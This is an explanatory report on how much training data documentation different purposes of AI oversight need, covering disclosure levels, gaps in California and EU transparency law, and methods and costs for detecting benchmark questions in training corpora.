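# How much training data documentation each purpose of AI oversight needs

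## What training data documentation is and the levels of detail it comes in

Training data documentation records what material a developer used to train an AI model, where it came from, on what terms the developer obtained it, and how the developer altered it before training. All the material used, across every stage of training, is called the training corpus. For a large language model, most of the corpus is pretraining data, the text from which the model first learns, which developers measure in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then use a much smaller set, the post-training data, to shape the model's behaviour and skills. Documentation can be a page of general statements on a company's website, a file of contracts, a machine-readable list with one short entry per document (a manifest), or a copy of the corpus itself.

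People want training data documentation for different reasons. Researchers who compare models want to know whether the test questions were in the training data. Safety evaluators look for dangerous material, and people who investigate discrimination want to trace why a model treats one group worse than another. Authors, publishers and private individuals ask whether a developer used their text, and some ask for payment. A California Assembly committee also considered customers, justifying the state's training data bill, AB 2013, as a way to let Californians "make informed decisions about the AI systems they purchase". So far developers publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 points out of 100, compared with 58 the year before, and found that training data is among the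 subjects on which companies disclose least.

### How developers build a corpus, and what they lose on the way

Almost every step in building a corpus discards information, and developers cannot document that information later unless someone recorded it at the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full figures for the web portion of the corpus. The developers started from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cut-off at the end of 2024, and extracted the plain text from each page. This step loses the page's address unless the developer stores it with the text. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of pretraining on news text, lists the country domain, the regional domain and the identity of the outlet as information lost with the address. The date of the crawl and the site's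 rules for crawlers on that date can be lost in the same way.

When a developer buys or licenses text, the seller's name, the permitted uses and the expiry date are in the contract, not in the text. Unless someone records which files the contract covers, a colleague who opens them two years later cannot tell licensed text from crawled text.

Developers now also generate text with other models on a very large scale. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The team names the models that generated the text. For example, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, which the team did not check against reference answers. The lineage of synthetic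 data is a record of which model produced which text, with which instructions, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the finished text.

Filtering comes next. Ettinger and colleagues removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and whatever their classifier did not identify as English. Of 252.6 billion documents, 38.8 billion remained. Readers cannot tell from the final count alone whose text was removed, which matters because filters remove more of some groups' text than others'. One common filter discards text to which a small language model trained on Wikipedia assigns a low probability. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), such pipelines in effect screen out minority dialects and languages with few resources. A developer can avoid this loss by labelling text instead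 of deleting it. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), on models for search, describes 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents, each with a quality flag, a duplicate marker and a relevance score. The training-ready version holds 665 million pairs, but the developers released all 1.4 billion with their labels so that others can set different thresholds.

Then developers remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies, which reduced the web collection to 12.8 billion documents, then near-copies, and finally passages that recurred across the collection. They ended with 9.7 billion documents and 36.5 terabytes of text. They knowingly lost the count of how often each document had occurred, which is a weak sign of quality. Which copy developers keep also matters. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled of several near-copies, which may be a repost rather than the original.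 The K2 Team ranks its sources and keeps the copy from the higher-ranking one, so an encyclopedia article that appears in both the Wikipedia file and a web crawl counts only as Wikipedia. A newspaper's article could therefore be in such a corpus under another source's name, even if a search for the newspaper's own site finds nothing.

Developers then mix the remaining pool of text, taking less of some sources and repeating others. In the Olmo 3 corpus, ordinary web pages fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix, while mathematical web pages rose from 34.1 billion to 152 billion. A description of the pool would therefore misstate what the model learned from. Some developers also join texts at this stage. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes deleting repeated sentences within a document and then packing documents from the same web domain together, which blurs the boundaries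 between them.

Post-training datasets are small, but they draw on one another in complicated ways. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used software agents to trace 83 widely used post-training datasets back to their sources by reading papers, web pages and read-me files. They found 430 datasets connected by 971 derivation links, most of which had not been systematically recorded. In one collection, open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the entries were redundant because the same source had been included through more than one dataset.

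A developer that keeps no records while building a corpus ends up unable to answer questions about it. In an appendix, *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial procurement, lists the details that are unavailable for roughly 25 billion tokens of filtered web text: the original volume, cut-off date, language mix, filter thresholds and deduplication method. The paper also cautions against treating the amounts of text generated, retained and used in training as one quantity, which the project's metadata do not separate.

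### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures into two levels by whether the recipient gets a description of the data or some form of access to it. The paper then divides these two levels into five.

A dataset description (1a) consists of statements about the data, such as its size, sources, dates and processing, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. For example, OpenAI states in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and that its datasets contain trillions of tokens. This document is also a public summary, meaning a description of training content that a developer publishes, often because a law requires it. Level 1a also includes the number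 of documents that Ettinger and colleagues report for each filtering step, so descriptions at this level can vary greatly in detail.

A supply-chain description (1b) covers how the developer obtained the data: the method of collection, licences, vendors, consent, and the people who wrote or labelled it. When Ettinger and colleagues gathered 238 million academic PDFs, they reported that their crawler identified itself as AI2Bot, obeyed robots.txt (the file that sets out what crawlers may fetch from a website), and did not bypass paywalls, none of which could be learned from the PDFs themselves.

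With a membership query (2a), someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the corpus. In *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*, Breunig (2023) recounts an early attempt to get such an answer under California's consumer privacy law. OpenAI replied that it had searched its training data for his verified personal data, although he had never supplied any. He could not tell whether the company had searched for "Drew Breunig" or "Peter Breunig", or whether it had searched at all. The difficulty is partly technical. Shen and colleagues note that feasibility depends on how long and distinctive the text is, because overlap between two texts is a fuzzy notion. The K2 Team has built a search index over 994 million documents that returns the passages most similar to a query. This is close to a membership query, but someone still has to decide how similar a passage must be to count as a match.

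Sample access (2b) is the right to inspect part of the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues released both the full Olmo 3 mix and a smaller one of 157 billion tokens and 104 million documents, in nearly the same proportions, for researchers with less computing power. Shen and colleagues also include in this level the instructions a developer used to generate synthetic data.

Full access (2c) makes all of the training data available. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released the entire pretraining dataset of a small model. They also fixed the order in which the model received the data, deriving it from a random seed and the corpus manifests, so that an outsider can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published one bit for bit.

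The levels are only partly cumulative, although their numbering suggests that each includes those below it. Shen and colleagues list 1a, 2a and 2b as levels that full access would also provide, but they do not list supply-chain information. A person who has read every document in a corpus still does not know whether the writers consented or what the annotators earned.

The levels are easier to compare using a fictional developer whose training corpus has 20 sources, 10 billion documents and 26 terabytes of text, plus 2 million post-training examples. This scale is realistic, since the Olmo 3 pool holds 9.97 billion documents and the K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data.

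| Level | What the fictional developer would hand over |
|---|---|
| Dataset description (1a) | A statement of the 20 sources, their sizes and dates, and the filters applied |
| Supply-chain description (1b) | For each source, the licence or crawling rules and the vendor; for the 2 million examples, who wrote them and on what pay |
| Membership query (2a) | A yes or no on whether a given article is in the corpus |
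| Sample access (2b) | For example, 10 million documents drawn at random, about 26 gigabytes |
| Full access (2c) | All 26 terabytes and all 2 million examples |

### Granularity, coverage and access

Requests for "detailed" documentation tend to conflate three things. One of these is granularity, the smallest unit that a record describes: a whole source, a web domain, a document or a passage. For the fictional developer, a record by source has 20 entries and fits on a page, while a record by document has 10 billion. Granularity can also vary within the corpus. There is only one post-training example for every 5,000 documents, so the developer might describe each example individually and the rest of the corpus by source.

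Coverage is the share of the corpus that the record describes. The fictional developer could have a flawless manifest for 18 sources and nothing for the other two, and an average across all 20 would hide the gap. Real releases have such gaps too, even very open ones. The K2 Team lets anyone download its 21.6 terabytes, document by document. It does not redistribute the public datasets it took from other organisations, or its multilingual text, which makes up roughly 7% of the pretraining mixture. For these parts it gives dataset names and approximate token counts, and a reader who wants the documents has to look for them at the original publishers. For the later stages of training, it provides pipelines that others can use to regenerate the data. The release therefore combines several granularities, and its coverage depends on which one the reader needs. Coverage can also extend over time.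 In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document under European law, OpenAI applies its statements on the types and quantities of data to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

Access, meaning who may see the record, varies independently of the other two. Shen and colleagues cite a ruling in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, in which a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. Data owners can examine single sentences in such an inspection, but the public sees none of it. By contrast, anyone can read OpenAI's Californian summary, but its smallest unit is a broad category such as publicly available data. The fictional developer could keep a manifest of 10 billion lines that only an appointed auditor may open, and also publish a page on its website about its 20 sources.

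## How to work out what detail a purpose needs

People who ask for "more transparency" about training data rarely say whether they want a record with 20 entries or one with 10 billion. Environmental regulators have a similar problem deciding how much soil, water or ash to sample. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends that staff decide how they will use data before collecting it. One example in EPA's *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) is an incinerator whose ash may contain too much cadmium. The plant manager has to send each container of ash either to a municipal landfill or to a far more expensive one for hazardous waste, so the team tests each container. An average for a whole year's ash would be cheaper to produce, but the manager could not use it to decide where to send any particular container.

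### A procedure in six steps

The same reasoning works for training data.

1. State the question. It should be specific enough that someone could give a wrong answer to it. "Is the training data well documented?" is too vague, whereas "Does the training corpus of this model contain this novel?" is not.

2. Name the decision that depends on the answer. The EPA asks planners to write down what they would do for each possible answer. The novelist might claim payment or drop the matter. If every answer leads to the same action, the question does not justify a disclosure. Consumers who want to avoid products trained on personal data are close to this position. A one-line statement would answer their question, but Shen and colleagues point out that developers often train on as much of the internet as they can, so consumers may have no alternative product to choose.

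3. Find the unit that the decision is about: the corpus, a source, a document, a passage, a person or a work. A record that describes only larger units cannot settle the decision. A record of smaller units can, but only if someone can connect its entries to the right unit. If the novel is spread over 300 web pages, a manifest with the address and date of each page does not show that they belong to one book.

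4. Fix the tolerable error. A false alarm and a miss usually have different costs. At the incinerator, a false alarm wastes money on disposal, while a miss can put cadmium into the groundwater. The tolerable error also determines whether a sample is enough. Suppose that 2% of the fictional developer's 10 billion documents are in Spanish. A random sample of 10,000 documents would give that share to within about 0.3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Now suppose that 200 documents explain how to make a nerve agent. A random sample of 10 million documents would miss all of them about four times out of five.

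5. Choose the least revealing record that can settle the question within that error. Disclosure can expose trade secrets, personal data and copyrighted text. The numbering of the five levels of disclosure is a poor guide to how much each one exposes. A membership query (2a) reveals one fact about one document, whereas a dataset description (1a) that includes the exact proportions of the mix could give a competitor much of the recipe.

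6. Check whether the data can settle the question at all. A developer can give extra weight to examples from a minority group, so a representative dataset is, as Shen and colleagues put it, neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. When a decision depends on what a model does, it is usually better to test the model, and to turn to the data afterwards to find out why it behaves that way. Anyone who suspects this at the outset should make this check first.

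The EPA expects planners to repeat its steps, with little effort at first and more as the consequences of a wrong answer become more serious. The novelist could start with a public list of sources and ask for a membership query only if the list includes a collection of books. For studies that do not lead directly to a decision, planners state how much uncertainty they can accept in an estimate. A researcher who wants to know what share of a corpus is machine-generated can use the procedure this way.

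### Minimum disclosures for 14 aims

Shen and colleagues list 14 aims of data transparency and match each to the minimum disclosure that would serve it. The right-hand column below adds a judgement on whether that disclosure would be enough if it were true. Ensuring that it is true is a separate problem, which they call the enforcement gap.

| Aim | Minimum, according to Shen and colleagues | Would it be enough? |
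|---|---|---|
| Know whether the corpus contains citizens' personal information | 1a and 1b | Yes, as a general answer |
| Choose products that do not use personal data | 1a | Yes, if such products exist |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the corpus | 2a | Yes, if the search covers variants of the name |
| Be assured that data collection was diverse | 1a and 1b | Only if it gives the share of each source |
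| Be assured of data quality | 1a and 1b | It shows the steps taken, not the result |
| Judge whether predictions can be trusted for one's own profile | 1a and 1b | No |
| Be assured that the data is representative | 2b or 2c | Yes, and a random sample will usually do |
| Be assured of copyright protection | 2a | Yes, for works that the owner can submit |
| Be assured that the developer complies with copyright and licensing law | 1b | Only if it matches licences to files |
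| Check compliance with other companies' terms of use | 1b | Only if it includes the lineage of synthetic data |
| Be assured that the corpus does not overlap with tests | 1a (processing) | No |
| Check whether particular test questions are in the corpus | 2a | Only if the search also finds reworded questions |
| Choose services whose data workers receive fair pay | 1b | Yes |
| Check that no forced or child labour went into the data | 1b | Yes, if it covers subcontractors |

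The table is most convincing where the decision is about one person or one work. A novelist can't learn from a general statement about a corpus whether it contains a particular novel, so a membership query is the minimum. The row on representativeness is also convincing. An auditor has to look at documents drawn at random, because the developer's categories may not match the groups the auditor is interested in. The rows on labour rightly list supply-chain information as necessary, since even full access to the texts would not replace it.

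Shen and colleagues use the table to identify a "specification gap", in which a law's stated aims need more disclosure than the law requires. California's AB 2013 makes developers say whether their datasets include personal information, but residents who want to know whether a developer used their own data would need a membership query. No current policy mandates one, according to Shen and colleagues. Part of the gap opened when legislators amended the bill after critics raised doubts about feasibility and trade secrets. They changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges for the number of data points.

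The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. According to its preamble, the public summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to exercise and enforce their rights. For scraped text, developers must list the top 10% of domains, while smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They do not have to identify specific works, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. A photographer with a small website will therefore probably not find it on the list, whether or not the developer used the photographs. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rights holders' questions about particular domains. The European Parliament's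 resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) called for an itemised list of all the protected content used in training. The Commission replied that it would explore "complementary mechanisms".

The photographer cannot tell from the list whether there is any reason to enquire further. This weakens a possible defence of the European rule, that this gap is smaller than it looks because lawmakers may have meant the summary only as a starting point for further enquiries. The defence rests on the preamble, which asks for a summary that is comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed".

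### Where the table sets the minimum too low

In the least convincing row, a description of data processing counts as assurance that a corpus does not overlap with tests. Ettinger and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3, published such a description, reporting that they had searched the data for a late stage of pretraining for word sequences that also occur in benchmarks and removed the matches. Nevertheless, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test set in a post-training dataset for the same family of models. The developers have since fixed this error. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item in different words. They then tried published methods of removing test questions,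 and no single method caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

A developer can therefore describe its filtering truthfully and in detail even when large parts of a test remain in the corpus. The description shows which precautions the developer took, but to be sure there is no overlap, someone has to search the corpus for the test questions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that contamination is difficult to verify, so it is odd that their minimum for this row is so low.

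Under the row about a person's own profile, someone who wonders whether a model's predictions are reliable for people like them would receive a list of sources and an account of how the developer collected the data. This information cannot settle the question, by Shen and colleagues' own argument about representative datasets. It would be better to test the model on cases like theirs.

Throughout, the table specifies the type of record but not how detailed it must be or how much of the data it must cover. A single sentence about licences and a contract for every file both count as level 1b. A developer could truthfully say it has licences for its news data even if the contracts don't cover two million of the articles. Anyone who uses the table to draft a requirement has to add the unit to be documented and the amount of error allowed.

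The table also has no row for dangerous capabilities. Shen and colleagues mention "dangerous answers" only in passing, as an undesirable behaviour that better data might prevent. But safety evaluators have questions about training data too, such as which documents taught a model something harmful and whether somebody planted text to make it misbehave. A description of the corpus would probably not answer either question, since a few hundred documents among billions may be enough to have either effect.

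### Four questions about the fictional developer

Suppose the fictional developer publishes only a dataset description (1a), which is a list of its 20 sources. Four organisations try to use it.

A news agency has licensed its archive to the developer for a flat fee per model. To know whether to send an invoice for the latest model, it only needs to know whether the developer used the archive. A list of sources is enough for this, without details of individual documents, as long as the list describes the mix that the model was trained on and not the larger pool.

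A hospital is choosing between two models, and the fictional developer's model leads by 15 questions on a medical test of 500. The hospital wants to know whether the model leads only because test questions leaked into its training corpus. Fewer than 15 leaked questions could be enough, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some of a test's questions can also improve a model's answers to the rest. The hospital can therefore tolerate very little overlap, and it needs to know about individual passages. The source list is too coarse for this, because one of its 20 entries is a web crawl with billions of pages. The remedy that reveals least about the corpus is for an auditor to search it for the 500 questions, including reworded versions, and report only the number of matches. The hospital could also avoid the problem by testing both models on newly written questions.

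A government safety institute has to decide whether to advise against releasing a model, and wants to know whether the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The source list shows that the training corpus includes chemistry papers, but so do many large corpora, and this does not show what the model learned. A more detailed list would not help, because the decision depends on what the model can do, so the institute should test it. If the model is dangerous, searching individual documents could help the developer work out what to remove before training the next one.

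A school board has tested the model and found that it gives lower marks to essays in Nigerian English. The board wants to know whether the developer's filters removed too much Nigerian English from the training data. If so, it would ask for a model trained on differently filtered data. The source list shows where the text came from, but not which variety of English it is in or what the filters discarded. The board needs to know the share of Nigerian English before and after filtering. If the developer kept the unfiltered data, an auditor could estimate both shares from random samples without showing the board any of the text. A large drop would make the filters a plausible cause of the lower marks, but the developer would have to train a comparison model to confirm it.

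### One disclosure for everyone, or one for each purpose

The procedure produces a separate requirement for each purpose, which some transparency advocates think is the wrong approach. In *Sufficiently detailed*, a policy brief from the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) argued that the legitimate interests in training data include privacy, scientific freedom, protection from discrimination, cultural and linguistic diversity, and fair competition as well as copyright. They proposed one template to serve all these interests. A single template would let regulators check every developer against the same form and help outsiders compare developers.

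A broad disclosure can also serve people whose questions nobody has foreseen. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, makes this case for lists of web domains. FineWeb, a large public dataset, contains pages from 4 million domains. The largest 1,000 account for 13% of the pages and the largest 10,000 for 28%. A developer can publish those 10,000 names without predicting who will use them, and a journalist, a privacy regulator and a linguist can visit the same sites to look for different things. The think tank Open Future wanted developers to go further, and its *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* objected to a plan to list only the larger datasets, since people need a complete list to exercise their rights.

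Shen and colleagues take the opposite view. They warn that "disclosures aimed at addressing too many things may cause confusion", and advise legislators to focus on clear objectives. They give the example of American home loans, where borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms and find it hard to understand the risks. Narrow requirements can also be cheaper and less intrusive. The hospital, for example, needs only one number from the fictional developer. Even supporters of broad disclosure accept some of these points. In the post on the European template, Hugging Face warns that a single format for all types of data could obscure the details that matter most for each. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* strongly encourages direct access to datasets, but concedes that this would be hard to require universally.

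The argument about overload is weaker for training data than for home loans. Few consumers will read a list of 10,000 domains, but journalists and researchers can search one in seconds, and Shen and colleagues want such intermediaries to interpret disclosures for the public. A more serious problem is that it is hard to judge when general-purpose disclosure is good enough. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five public summaries with a framework of 242 metrics. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, received 97.14% for "usefulness", which the framework measures by how accessible and comprehensible the information is. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not involve rights holders or other intended readers in the assessment. A summary can therefore score highly for usefulness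 even if a novelist cannot use it to find out whether a developer copied a particular book.

Purpose-by-purpose rules help only people whose purpose the legislators thought of. For example, if a legislature had adopted Shen and colleagues' table as it stands, safety evaluators would not have been entitled to any records.

A combination is probably best. Broad public lists of sources and domains are fairly easy to produce, and they help people work out what to ask. Decisions about a particular work, person or passage need something that a longer public summary can't replace, such as a query that the developer must answer on request. Questions that nobody has asked yet are mainly a reason for developers to keep detailed records, whether or not they publish them. If a new question comes up in three years, a developer can search an unpublished manifest for the answer.

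## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers and customers use to compare models. If the questions were in a model's training corpus, the model may answer them from memory, which makes its score a poor guide to how it will do on new problems. Researchers call this contamination. The hospital in the previous section has to rule out contamination before it can trust one model's lead of 15 questions in 500. Anyone who has the corpus can search it for the questions, but someone who has only the model must look for traces of them in its behaviour, and the methods for doing so were still unreliable in 2026.

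### Searching for shared runs of words

Most developers look for runs of consecutive words that appear in both a test question and a training document. A run of n words is called an n-gram, so a run of 13 words is a 13-gram. The search has five steps.

1. Normalise both texts, so that differences in capital letters, punctuation or encoding do not hide a match.

2. Cut every test question into overlapping runs of a fixed length. A question of 30 words contains 18 runs of 13 words: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on.

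3. Turn each run into a short number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same words. Computers compare numbers much faster than text.

4. Store the numbers in an index, with a note of which test question each one came from.

5. Cut every training document in the same way, look up each run in the index, and flag the documents with enough matches.

*MixtureVitae* checked its corpus of 211 billion tokens for benchmark questions using 13-grams. It first put the text into lower case and removed the most common English words, then dropped exam instructions and other stock phrases. It flagged a document if the document shared at least three different 13-grams with a benchmark and these made up at least 0.1% of all its 13-grams. Of 345.7 million documents, it flagged 0.142%. Most of these matched HumanEval (341,554 documents) or MBPP (303,558), which are both programming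 tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, matched 33,922.

The 0.1% rule makes questions in long documents easy to miss. A 32-word question contains 20 runs. In a document with 30,000 different runs, those 20 would make up only 0.07% of the total, so the search would not flag the question.

*K2-Horizon* describes a more elaborate search. The K2 Team used runs of 8 tokens for questions and split each test item into question, answer and accompanying passage, so that a document with the whole item scores higher than one with only the question. The program extends each match token by token, then computes a score that gives rare runs more weight than common ones. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, a total of 88,625 in the first 30 datasets. Almost 85% of the matches were with MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Data written as instructions and answers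 had the highest contamination rate, 0.026% of documents.

The team scanned its data for matches to 208 benchmarks, but removed them only for the 18 on which it reports results (27 entries in its list, because some benchmarks have several parts). If a customer tests the models on one of the other benchmarks, any matches the team found for it were left in the data. A useful account of decontamination therefore has to name the benchmarks for which matches were removed, as well as describe the method.

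The rates for the two corpora are not comparable, because the teams chose different run lengths, thresholds and benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed leading developers' disclosures and found run lengths from 10 to 20, while the developers of GPT-4 looked for strings of 50 characters instead. Short runs produce false alarms from common phrases, but long runs miss copies with small edits. For example, changing every 13th word leaves no 13-word run intact. The K2 Team acknowledges that its search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

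The developers of MixtureVitae also checked whether the matches had affected their results by deleting the test problems that shared a 13-gram with the corpus and scoring their model again. Its accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.54 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and stayed at 0.38 on MBPP. They concluded that leaked questions could not explain the model's strength in mathematics and programming. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that word-for-word copies do not explain it, because the reduced tests still included any problems that the corpus contained in different words.

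### Test questions in other words

A semantic duplicate of a test question may not share any long run of words with it. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training document as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test question. For example, one MBPP question requires a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and they found that Olmo 3's training corpus contains such a function in another programming language. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers had published the corpus.

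The researchers took a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, which they put at about 260 gigabytes of text. A language model converted each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, they ranked the corpus by similarity. Another language model then judged whether 100 of the closest candidates from each dataset were duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted. To test the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test question was a special case of the training problem, so the researchers probably undercounted duplicates.

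Even so, every MBPP question and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that returned one result per question would have missed most of the duplicates. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the training problem had a different story but the same algorithm.

Published decontamination methods caught few of these pairs. The best method, used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs but only 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Nearly all the methods compare strings of words or characters, so better settings are unlikely to solve the problem.

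The study found exact copies of questions from one benchmark, ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. About half of the puzzles were in the dataset for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are probably the reason. An ordinary overlap search can find exact copies, and it would have taken almost no compute on this dataset, which is only 483 megabytes.

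To measure how much semantic duplicates raise scores, the researchers used MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries of which they had found no duplicates in the corpus. They rewrote half of the mysteries, keeping the logic and changing the story, and trained Olmo 3 on the new versions. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half that the researchers had held back. On a different set of detective puzzles, the model did no better than before. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at one test without getting better at the skill. The evidence that the skill didn't improve is weak, because the model scored 28% on the other puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement.

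The researchers repeated the experiment with a more realistic amount of duplication. For MBPP, 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% of the corpus were duplicates, which suggests that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with new versions of 125 mysteries, four of each. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the held-back mysteries than the same models after training on ordinary examples alone.

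This figure depends heavily on a rate that the researchers borrowed from MBPP. Murder mysteries in the style of MuSR are apparently much less common on the web than beginner programming exercises like those in MBPP. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of the gap after ten arose because the model trained without duplicates had got worse. The experiment shows that duplicates at this rate can add ten points to a score, but not that they usually do. A much smaller effect would matter for the hospital, since a lead of 15 questions in 500 is only three percentage points.

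It is also debatable whether all semantic duplicates should count as contamination. A programmer who has practised similar exercises has learned something useful, and a model may have too. After training on duplicates of MBPP questions, Olmo 3 also improved on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Scores also depend on features of the corpus unrelated to particular questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four corpora and found that, on all ten benchmarks, models did better when the word frequencies in their corpus were closer to those in the benchmark. They then selected documents from one corpus to match seven of the benchmarks more closely. Scores on those seven rose, while scores on four other tests showed no trend.

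No sharp line separates a copied question from a well-chosen textbook, so an auditor has to decide before the search which kinds of similarity count as contamination. If a hospital wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar cases, a reworded copy of a test case should count, but a textbook chapter on the same disease should not.

### How much of the corpus to search, and at what price

Searching a sample takes less work than searching the whole corpus, but it is a poor way to find particular questions. If a question occurs in k documents and an auditor receives a random fraction f of the corpus, each copy falls outside the sample with probability 1 − f, so the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. A 1% sample misses a single copy 99% of the time and all of 100 copies 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten copies, the auditor would need 26% of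 the corpus.

A sample is more useful for detecting when a large part of a test has leaked. If each of the hospital's 500 questions appeared once in the corpus, a 1% sample would contain at least one of them 99% of the time. But if only 15 had leaked, which could be enough to explain the model's lead, the sample would contain none of them 86% of the time.

Searching the whole corpus is feasible, even when it has trillions of tokens. The method in the five steps above indexes the test questions, so the developer must search the whole corpus again for each new benchmark. The developer can instead index the corpus once and then look up any question in it. One such index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A computer can use it to find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The array is usually several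 times as large as the text.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. It stores every 32nd entry of the list and a compressed form of the text, from which the program works out the missing entries as needed. A single server with 128 virtual processors took 50 days to index 46 terabytes. Counting occurrences then takes less than half a second for a short phrase and up to 25 seconds for a string of 1,000 characters.

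Xu and colleagues used the index to check 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into strings of 50 characters and labelled it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the corpus. Half of the benchmarks had noticeable contamination, and the highest level was 40%, for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The SQuAD figure needs careful interpretation because, for reading tests, the researchers searched for the passage and not the questions about it. A model trained on a passage has an advantage, but a smaller one than a model also trained on the answers.

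*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of search to versions of a phrase in which similar words replace some of the originals, or a few words are missing or added. The program searched 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 0.3 seconds for 95% of queries. Among 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, an exact search flagged 338, and the softer search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real cases. In 11 of these, only details such as the numbers differed. For instance, a problem about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 appeared with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

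The softer search found few additional cases because it compares texts word by word. Yoneda and colleagues note that it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would also miss the same algorithm behind a different story. Finding such matches requires embeddings, which take far more computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours, for their 260 gigabytes. The fictional developer has 100 times as much data, 26 terabytes, which would take about 38,400 chip-hours. If an H100 rents for 2 to 4 dollars an hour, that would cost between $77,000 and $154,000.

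The 260-gigabyte figure is uncertain. The dataset sizes in the study's appendix add up to only about 67, possibly because the appendix lists a corpus of 6 trillion tokens as 6 terabytes. If 67 were correct, the cost would be about four times as high.

The table shows what each kind of search would require for the fictional developer's corpus, assuming that time and storage grow in proportion to the amount of text.

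| Search | What it finds | Preparing 26 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Word-for-word copies | 28 days on one large server, with an index of 11 terabytes |
| Soft | Copies with a few words replaced, added or missing | 9 days on one large server, with an index of 84 terabytes |
| By embedding | The same problem in other words, once a judge has checked the candidates | 38,400 chip-hours |

The developer does this work only once. Checking another benchmark then takes little more than the judge's work, which would be 50,000 comparisons for the hospital's 500 questions with 100 candidates each. The K2 Team built its search index, which uses embeddings, to find source material for synthetic data. The index splits the 994 million documents into 4 billion passages and compresses each passage's embedding to 16 bytes, for a total of 64 gigabytes. One machine with eight graphics chips answers about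 19 queries a second, so it could look up the hospital's questions in less than half a minute.

Searching post-training data takes little compute with any method. Olmo 3's largest post-training dataset is 3.08 gigabytes and has about 2 million examples, roughly as many as the fictional developer's. At the rate of the Olmo 3 study, computing its embeddings would take about five chip-hours.

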